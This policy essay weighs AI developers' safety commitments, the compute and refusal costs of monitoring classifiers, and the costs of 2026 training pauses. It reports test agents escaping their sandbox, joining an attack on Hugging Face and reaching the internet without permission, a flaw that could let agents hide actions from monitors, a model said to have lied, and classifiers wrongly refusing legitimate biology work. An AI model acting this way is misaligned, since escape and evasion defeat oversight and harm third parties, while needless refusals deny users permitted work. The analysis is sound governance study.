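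Another of Karnofsky's reasons is that the old policy put pressure on staff to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had could have forced a pause. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats this perverse incentive as one of the company's main justifications for changing the policy, alongside competition.

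The evidence of danger was also less clear than Anthropic had assumed in its old policy. Anthropic (2026) explains in the post accompanying the new version that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Karnofsky feared that a company pausing on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Some of the safeguards were not yet achievable anyway. The post cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that no one can currently protect a model reliably from theft by the most capable state hackers.

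Competition therefore explains only part of the change. A developer with no rivals would have had the same ambiguous tests and the same trouble with state hackers, although it could have waited for better answers and lost much less by doing so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

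The old policy did lead to some real safety work. Karnofsky credits it with much of the pressure to develop the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, work that required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. A voluntary promise seems to have worked when the target was difficult but manageable, and to have failed when keeping it might have left the company unable to keep up with its competitors.

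### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI also makes some of its safeguards depend on what others do. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, has had a clause about rivals that release dangerous models without comparable protection. OpenAI summarizes the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements".

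The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds several conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

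The conditions would stop two companies that both obeyed such a clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the rival whose weakness it cited. But the clause would still let a company lower its safeguards to just above the level of its least careful rival. The condition about overall risk may do little to prevent this, since the more dangerous the available models already are, the less another one adds to the total risk.

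Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a similar weakness, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Under both policies, a single reckless developer could release the others from some of their obligations.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, and the immediate pressure was for stricter safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's models had come close to the threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI was adding monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%, so a company will sometimes accept a large cost after a frightening incident, even during a race.

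### Have companies kept their promises?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent breaches. Gallagher describes several cases from this record in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

- **xAI.** In August 2025 the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.
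- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for hacking ability. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods.
- **Google.** In February 2026 it released an upgraded reasoning mode that more than doubled the earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and at first pointed to safety evaluations of that earlier model. It later said that it had done further evaluations before the launch.

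In each case the company interpreted its own rule in a way that let the release go ahead. Gallagher blames competition, which is plausible, but badly drafted rules could produce similar disputes. The Midas Project also looks for breaches, so its cases show that promises can fail but not how often companies keep them.

In July 2026, the public broadcaster Delaware Public Media reported that a third-party review had found the leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). This fits the race argument, but a company may drop a protocol because it has found something better rather than because it is losing ground to rivals. A fair count would also include the commitments that companies strengthened over the same period.

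Companies' own explanations need similar care. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from ai-today.org, summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic makes much the same argument. Both companies know their markets well, but a company that wants to loosen a promise also has a reason to blame its rivals.

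### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition for recruits can spread responsible practices among developers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Companies can also copy published safety techniques.

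In the two-company example, this changes the payoffs much as a fine would. If a company that hurries alone loses recruits and contracts worth more than $1 billion to its careful rival, being careful becomes the best choice for both. The result therefore depends on the size of the effect, and Amodei offers his own experience as evidence, without figures. He also says that the race to the bottom is "very real", and he sees a difficulty in his own strategy, because a company has more influence over others when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

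Some evidence suggests that practices spread between developers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies later added classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. Gallagher, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writes that twelve companies had published or updated such frameworks by 2025. The developers' two-stage screening systems have also converged.

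But companies may adopt the same practice without competing over it. Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of these policies and pitch it in 2023, so some of the similarity may come from shared advice. Companies facing the same engineering problem may also reach the same solution, as may have happened with the screening systems.

Governments asked for frameworks as well, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the major US developers promised to maintain and follow them. California, New York and the European Union have since made similar demands, and OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. A framework written to comply with a law is poor evidence that competitors inspire one another, although Anthropic argues that the voluntary policies helped shape those laws.

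Events in September 2026 show how hard it is to separate these causes. That month, Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with the kind of access an employee has. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint plan that included independent audits. The other companies may have been responding to Anthropic's example, but the government had called them together, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the whole industry.

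Talks about an industry body to test models had begun even earlier. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prompted the talks. Better evidence of a race to the top would be a costly practice that spread before any law, government meeting or serious incident created pressure for it. The 2023 frameworks come closest, but a company can publish a framework at little cost and later change the most expensive part, as Anthropic's revision showed.

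### Which safeguards does competition favour?

Recruits, customers and journalists can reward a developer only for what they can see. Competition therefore favours safeguards that downstream firms or members of the public can check and that improve the product they are buying. Published policies and risk reports also help a developer's reputation, and competitors can match them at little expense.

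Karnofsky hopes that companies will compete over the quality of their risk reports. They may, but they could focus their effort on the parts that readers notice. He worries that Anthropic's earlier emphasis on protecting its models from theft led it to neglect less glamorous security work across the company. That problem came from the company's own targets rather than competition, but rivals who judge one another by published targets could make it worse.

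Competition does much less to encourage safeguards that customers can't see, such as monitoring of models used only inside the company. Independent checks could help by making these safeguards visible, but that isn't enough when they mainly benefit people other than the customer. A customer may know exactly how a developer screens for biological weapons and still choose a cheaper or less restrictive model.

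Recruits are a partial exception, because some choose an employer based on its effect on the world. Their influence depends on how much companies need them, and it may decline as AI does more of the research.

Among safeguards, competition discourages delay the most. Most customers notice a late release only as a worse product, and rivals gain sales every week the developer waits. A company can bear a short delay alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work in 2026, but a long delay would be much harder to sustain unless its competitors had to wait too.

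## What does monitoring cost in computing and in wrongly blocked requests?

Competition makes developers especially sensitive to two drawbacks of monitoring. It takes extra computing, which makes a model more expensive to run, and it wrongly blocks some requests, which makes the model less useful. Anthropic has published figures for both at several stages in the life of its Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

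### The first version

Anthropic's earliest prototype classifiers could not have been sold. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, because the designers had prioritized resistance to attack. They were also built from the same model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a research review, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model.

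The team then greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects used to train the classifiers, reset the scores at which the classifiers intervene, and switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new version, with rules that covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. A version with broader rules refused about 1.74% of traffic.

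These figures are approximate. Anthropic estimated the 23.7% by applying a cost per token (a word or part of a word) to a sample of real queries, and assumed that the classifiers ran efficiently. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Chance could easily shift that count by eight in either direction, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

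### The arithmetic of a two-stage check

The system in Anthropic's January 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, costs far less, mainly because a probe, the cheap first check, passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025, give the cost of such a system as

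total cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the fraction of harmless exchanges that the first check passes on. They leave out dangerous exchanges because these are too rare to affect the bill.

For illustration, they assume that a probe uses 0.1% as much computing as the main model and that a large separate classifier uses 25%. In December 2025, Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check. If the classifier checks only that share, screening uses 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5% of the main model's computing, instead of the 25% needed to check every exchange. Nearly all of that 1.5% goes to the second check, so halving the share passed on would almost halve the total.

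The formula also shows why Anthropic replaced the small classifier it first used to screen exchanges. In an intermediate version of the system, that classifier used about a third as much computing as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The probe that replaced it uses almost no computing, so with 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Both results match those in Anthropic's 2026 paper.

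The probe takes numbers that the main model has already computed, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is unlikely to trigger it. If it flags an exchange, the final decision is based on both its score and the larger classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores is more accurate than using either alone.

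Cunningham and colleagues also tested a method between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained only the last of the layers a language model uses to process text, teaching it to recognise dangerous prompts while reusing the computation from the earlier layers. With an assumed computing overhead of about 4%, this worked slightly better than a separate classifier with an overhead of 25%. Using either a probe or the retrained layer as the first of two checks cut the total overhead more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The percentages are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The study did not test the methods against people trying to defeat them, but Anthropic later tested its probe-based system against about 1,700 hours of human attempts.

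Some of the savings had little to do with screening in stages. Moving from a single classifier to the intermediate version cut computing by a factor of 5.4, but a newer classifier model running on more efficient software would have cut it by a factor of 3 on its own.

### How far did refusals fall?

An increase of 0.38 percentage points is 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, while the new system's rate of 0.05% is 500. Anthropic compares these two figures when it reports an 87% fall, but the table in the 2026 paper lists the earlier system's rate as 0.073%, or 730 per million.

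The lower figure comes from a different version of the earlier system, and is probably lower mainly because Anthropic allowed that version fewer false alarms. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic rebuilt the old design to protect a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and gave it rules covering biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. Broader rules would normally cause more refusals, but Anthropic set the classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. In 2025, it had allowed the refusal rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns, and to be as high as 5% on those with only one.

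Anthropic also measured the two rates differently. The 2025 figure came from a sample of whole conversations, while the 2026 figure is the share of queries refused during the first week of real use. If conversations averaged five queries and each affected conversation had only one refused query, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries.

The 2026 table is therefore better for comparison. In the version below, a serious failure means a tester found a way to get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

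| System | Computing for screening (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Refusals per million queries | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 730 | 18.7 |
| One classifier judging question and answer together | 150 | 380 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 5.1 |

On this comparison, the computing used for screening fell by a factor of 29, but refusals fell by only about a third. Refusals rose from 360 to 500 per million in the final step, from the small classifier to the probe. Anthropic had found that probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its separate classifiers did, which may explain the rise. But the two systems protected different models at different times, so a change in users' requests may also have contributed.

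Some of the 500 refused requests may have been dangerous, so 500 is an upper limit on the number of mistaken refusals. The last column is less certain because the figure of 5.1 comes from a single serious failure in about 198,000 test queries, and a second failure would have doubled it.

The figure of about 1% for computing also needs checking, because Anthropic calculated it for traffic on Claude Opus 4 but measured the refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus models are more expensive to run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to their cost. However, if the rebuilt 2025 design cost about as much as the original, a 29-fold cut from the original's 23.7% would give roughly 0.8%, close to the reported figure. The large fall in computing costs is therefore much better established than the large fall in refusals.

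### What OpenAI's 20% covers

The overhead of roughly 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring seems very expensive next to Anthropic's 1%, but the two percentages measure different things.

OpenAI expresses the cost of monitoring as a share of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing used to run the monitored models and produce output. When OpenAI gave the estimate in August 2026, it required monitoring for tests and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol could use tools, for example to run code. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous at hacking, it required monitoring for all use with tools. Astra was still unreleased, so the estimate covers the cost of monitoring OpenAI's own research, not customers' conversations. The cost also varied substantially between kinds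 of work.

eWeek described the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster devoted to policing other models, which overstates it. If the monitored work uses 100 units of computing, the monitoring uses another 20, or a sixth of the combined total. OpenAI also did not disclose how much of its computing the system covers. If it covered 30%, the monitoring would add 6% to the whole bill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, correctly applied the percentage only to the work being monitored.

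OpenAI's monitors also have a harder task than Anthropic's classifiers, which look for one kind of content in a conversation. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and they may have to follow a long series of actions to find them. When something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down, which can take more computing than the activity under review. In the formula above, if the first check took no computing and an investigation took four times as much as the activity, investigating 5% of activity would produce an overhead of 20%.

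A false alarm from OpenAI's system can interrupt a costly experiment, whereas one from Anthropic's classifiers blocks an answer. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the company's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI has since extended this kind of monitoring to its customers. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI now monitors all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". A percentage for that traffic would be a better comparison with Anthropic's 1%, although the two systems are meant to detect different things.

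### Prices, waiting and lost customers

Suppose a developer charges a customer $100 and spends $60 on the computing to serve them, which leaves $40 for everything else. A safeguard that adds 23.7% to the computing bill would cost about $14 and reduce the $40 to $26. The developer would have to raise its price by about 14% to get back to $40. A safeguard that adds 1% would cost 60 cents, which the developer could easily absorb. A company in a price war would therefore gain much less by dropping the cheaper safeguard.

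Monitoring also takes up chips that a developer could use to train its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. Customers may have to wait longer for better models, even if OpenAI never charges them for the monitoring.

An overhead percentage also leaves out the cost of building and testing a safeguard. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people testing its later classifiers. A small developer would need much the same testing as a large one but would have fewer customers to spread the cost across.

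Screening need not slow most answers, since Anthropic's classifiers check a reply while the model is writing it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a two-stage system delays only the small fraction of requests sent to the second check. But these are the requests that look suspicious, so a toxicologist will wait more often than someone planning a holiday.

Wrongful refusals can cost more than the computing used for monitoring. Suppose running a model costs one cent per request and monitoring adds 1%, or $100 per million requests. If the system wrongly refuses 500 of those requests, the refusals cost more than the added computing if each one costs the user more than 20 cents, which is less than a researcher earns in a minute. The comparison would change for long tasks that cost several dollars each to run. Even then, the developer pays for the computing but not for the time users lose.

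Refusals also fall unevenly across users. If 1% of requests concerned advanced biology or chemistry and accounted for half of the 500 refusals, the system would refuse 250 of those 10,000 requests, or 2.5%, which is 50 times the average rate. A scientist who sent 40 such requests a day would be refused about once a day. At the average rate, a user sending the same number would be refused about once every seven weeks.

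Refusals are more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If an AI agent needs 200 requests to finish a job and each has a 0.05% chance of refusal, refusals will interrupt about 10% of jobs. At 2.5%, they would interrupt nearly every job. Refusals tend to cluster in particular projects, so they would affect fewer jobs than this calculation implies, but they would interrupt those jobs repeatedly.

Biologists and security specialists are especially likely to be wrongly blocked, because many of their legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. A vaccine researcher may ask how a virus infects cells, and a company testing its own network may ask the same questions as an intruder. If classifiers keep blocking these customers, they may take all their business elsewhere, including work that was never blocked. If a laboratory that pays $50,000 a year leaves after 20 refusals, the developer loses an average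 of $2,500 in yearly revenue per refusal.

Developers do respond to this pressure. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false positives. Many biologists regained a useful tool. But the model still blocked dual-use work, meaning work that could serve either harmful or beneficial ends, in fields such as virology and toxicology, so some researchers in those fields still could not use it for their ordinary work. To judge whether the change was good, outsiders would also need to know how many more dangerous requests now get through.

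The change came seven months after Anthropic announced a refusal rate of 0.05%. A low average refusal rate on one model evidently does not guarantee a low rate on the next, which may be more capable and need broader rules.

### What regulators can learn from the falling cost

Early estimates of a safeguard's cost can be far too high. A regulator who judged the classifiers by their prototype would have concluded that no company could reasonably use them, since hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot that refused 44% of requests. The January 2025 figures implied that developers would need almost a quarter more computing, which within a year was more than 20 times too high. If a company objects to a proposed rule because of its cost, the regulator should ask when the company made its estimate and what it has since done to reduce the cost. The rule could also require a new estimate after a year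 or two.

The estimate should also state which model the safeguard protects, what the safeguard looks for, and whether the refusal rate counts conversations or single requests. Otherwise a company could truthfully describe much the same design as causing either 3,800 refusals per million or 730. A company could easily meet a limit on refusals alone by letting more dangerous requests through, so a regulator needs to know both how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests and how often it misses dangerous ones, measured at the same setting.

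Anthropic's success is weaker evidence about other kinds of safeguards. Its classifiers screen for a narrow range of content that written rules can describe fairly well, and signs of that content usually appear in the conversation. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a downstream firm using the model over the internet normally lacks. Such a firm would have to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the developer's screening.

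A developer also has the strongest reason to reduce the costs it has to pay. The computing bill for Anthropic's classifiers fell much further than their refusal rate, though refusals may be harder to reduce. When a safeguard's main drawback is lost privacy or extra work for downstream firms, the developer has less reason to reduce it.

Investigating what AI agents have done can be expensive even when other AI models do most of the reading. After the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation organisation METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the AI analysis at roughly $400,000. This was a single investigation of an unusually complicated incident, so it is a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring. But METR also had doubts about the accuracy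 of its AI assistants' reports, and a cheaper classifier would not reduce the human time needed to check them.

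## What does a delay cost, and who bears it?

A developer may also have to hold a model back, or stop training it, until a safeguard is ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in the second half of 2026.

### The delays of 2026

The first delays followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. OpenAI discovered it on 20 July and moved to shut it down. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company has since acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet.

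OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. On 7 August it also slowed Astra after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), internal work on the model had to stop if it did not meet stricter security requirements.

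OpenAI's two-week pause was already over when the company announced it on 18 August. But its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale, and a significant number of Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An agent with no permission to use the internet had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

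On 28 September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls this a delay, while Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October. In November the company released a later version (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so customers seem to have waited weeks rather than months for a better model.

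On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January, though there had been no incident. He wanted time to better protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January.

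Delaying a release protects people from what customers might do with a model, or from what the model might do while they use it. A delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. To prevent such harm, a developer has to pause training or testing.

### Four different costs

A pause can leave computing and staff idle. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion a year for the chips it uses in training, or about $58 million a week. If it can use 70% of them for something else during a pause, the idle 30% costs it about $17 million a week. During the 2026 pauses, OpenAI still ran smaller training jobs and used its agents to attack its own defences. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Their earlier work on making models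 more capable now goes more slowly.

The developer may also lose ground to its rivals. In an essay passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers. Each week of delay also matters more as research speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now represent as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

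A policymaker should not count everything a developer loses from a delay as a loss to society. If a business switches from Claude to Gemini, Anthropic loses a contract and Google gains one. The business is worse off only if Gemini serves it less well. The public has more reason to worry about a change in which developer leads if the new leader is less careful.

A delay also postpones revenue from the next model. Suppose that model would bring in an extra $4 billion during a year on sale. If a six-week delay moves the whole year back, the developer receives the same money later, which costs it about $46 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. But if rivals will make the model obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses six weeks of extra sales, or about $460 million. The same delay can therefore cost ten times as much, depending on what rivals do.

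Finally, users receive the benefits later. Some of these benefits are not part of the developer's revenue, because users often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If a better model would be worth $2 a week more than its price to each of 50 million people, every week of delay costs them $100 million in total. Some losses are permanent. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, a six-week delay to its release could mean about 115 more deaths. However, a delay in training does not always delay the release, since solving a safety problem early may shorten the tests at the end.

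### Why revenue per day is a poor measure

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day over 92 days. At that rate, it would take in $1.2 billion in 11 days, the length of the second pause, which sounds like a very high price for fixing some flaws in a sandbox.

But OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT and its other existing products during the pause, and even released new models that month. If the work on hold would eventually have raised revenue by 10%, OpenAI would lose about $11 million for each day that the next release slipped, or $120 million for 11 days. That estimate is too high if OpenAI could make up some of the time later, or if the extra sales would have increased its computing bills. Revenue in the third quarter, which included the first pause and most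 of the second, was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. But most of the effect on sales would come later, so strong revenue during a pause does not prove that the pause cost little.

Revenue per day is a more useful measure of cost when a company has to withdraw a product than when it postpones one. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, and customers lost access to Claude Fable 5. *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (Axios, 2026) describes automated work stopping mid-task and companies hurrying to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Customers had access again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They had already built Fable 5 into their work, whereas nobody yet depended on the model that Anthropic postponed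 in November. Finding a flaw before release is therefore usually cheaper than withdrawing the product afterwards.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the postponement, and investors did not seem alarmed. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, so one day's price is weak evidence of what the delay cost. A share price also reflects what investors expect shareholders to gain and leaves out most of what users lose by waiting.

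### When is one more week of testing worthwhile?

A developer should test for another week if the chance of finding a fixable flaw, multiplied by the expected harm that fixing it would prevent, is greater than the benefits lost by waiting. If testers have a 25% chance of finding and fixing a serious flaw, and that flaw would have a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, the extra week has a 5% chance of averting that disaster.

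Suppose the disaster would cause $10 billion of harm, and each week of delay costs society $200 million, mostly because users receive the benefits later.

| Testing period | Chance of averting the disaster | Expected harm averted | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 5% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Third week | 1% | $100 million | $200 million |
| All three weeks | 6% | $600 million | $600 million |

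The first two weeks are worthwhile because together they gain $100 million, but the third loses the same amount. The total for all three weeks is zero, which hides this difference. A developer should therefore judge each additional week by what that week would add.

Some tests take longer than a week to produce results. If testers spend the first week building their equipment and find flaws only in the second, a developer that weighed only the coming week's cost and benefit would never start the test. The developer should instead compare the cost and benefit of the whole test.

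The developer may also choose differently from what would be best for society. Suppose it would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, and each week of waiting costs it $60 million in lost sales and idle chips. Two weeks of testing would then save it an expected $50 million but cost it $120 million, so it would release the model immediately. The same gap between private and social losses leads developers to spend too little on other safeguards.

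Outsiders cannot yet apply the rule to the delays of 2026 because they do not know the probabilities. The September pause uncovered real flaws, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how likely they were to cause harm. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But he noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

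A delay can also protect people less than its length suggests. OpenAI spent two weeks on security in the summer, but an agent still reached the internet in September. Kahn reasonably concludes that the new controls were insufficient, though they may have prevented other escapes, and the known damage was much smaller in September than in July. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. If the problem remains, a company can bear the full cost of a delay and receive only part of the benefit.

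Developers can sometimes find flaws without stopping work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, though they had not verified the repairs. A review that runs alongside training adds little delay, so a developer can justify it even when the chance of finding a flaw is fairly low.

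### What a society can learn by waiting

Economists have asked a similar question on a larger scale, which is how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's but which may cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes the technology seem safer. If a disaster does happen, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it.

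If a society thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and any danger has a 50% chance of coming to light each year, then one year without trouble lowers that estimate to 11%, and a second lowers it to 6%. The society can then adopt the technology with more confidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's model finds that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. It also finds that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they do not pay for all the damage.

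They find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This is partly because an industry that waits a year gives up only that year's benefit, while one that adopts the technology and cannot switch back may suffer the damage forever. Suppose the damage starts at $1 billion a year and society discounts the future at 5% a year. The total value of the damage today is $25 billion if it grows by 1% a year and $50 billion if it grows by 3%.

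Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends heavily on whether people learn about the danger while they wait. If regulators learn about harms only when people use the technology, a year of waiting leaves the 20% chance in the example unchanged. Faster adoption would then reveal problems sooner and let regulators respond. Gans finds this argument for faster adoption stronger when society can reverse its decision to adopt.

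Both arguments apply to AI, but to different dangers. Testers can look for ways out of a sandbox before release, and during the September pause they found some within days. It would be much harder to learn in a laboratory how a chatbot companion affects teenagers over two years. In the rule for one more week, the chance of finding that kind of flaw is close to zero, so a longer delay would add cost and very little protection.

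A small release can help with dangers that appear only in use. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released some models to selected partners first. The developer learns from real use while fewer people face the risk, and it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This is a poor way to learn about the risk of biological weapons, since withdrawing the model would not undo an attack. A small release also does not help if the danger arises before any customer has the model, as it did at Hugging Face.

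### The comparison with new drugs

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, journalists can identify and interview the victims. If it delays a good drug, some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but their families may never know that. The regulator therefore has a reason to be too cautious, since it is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one.

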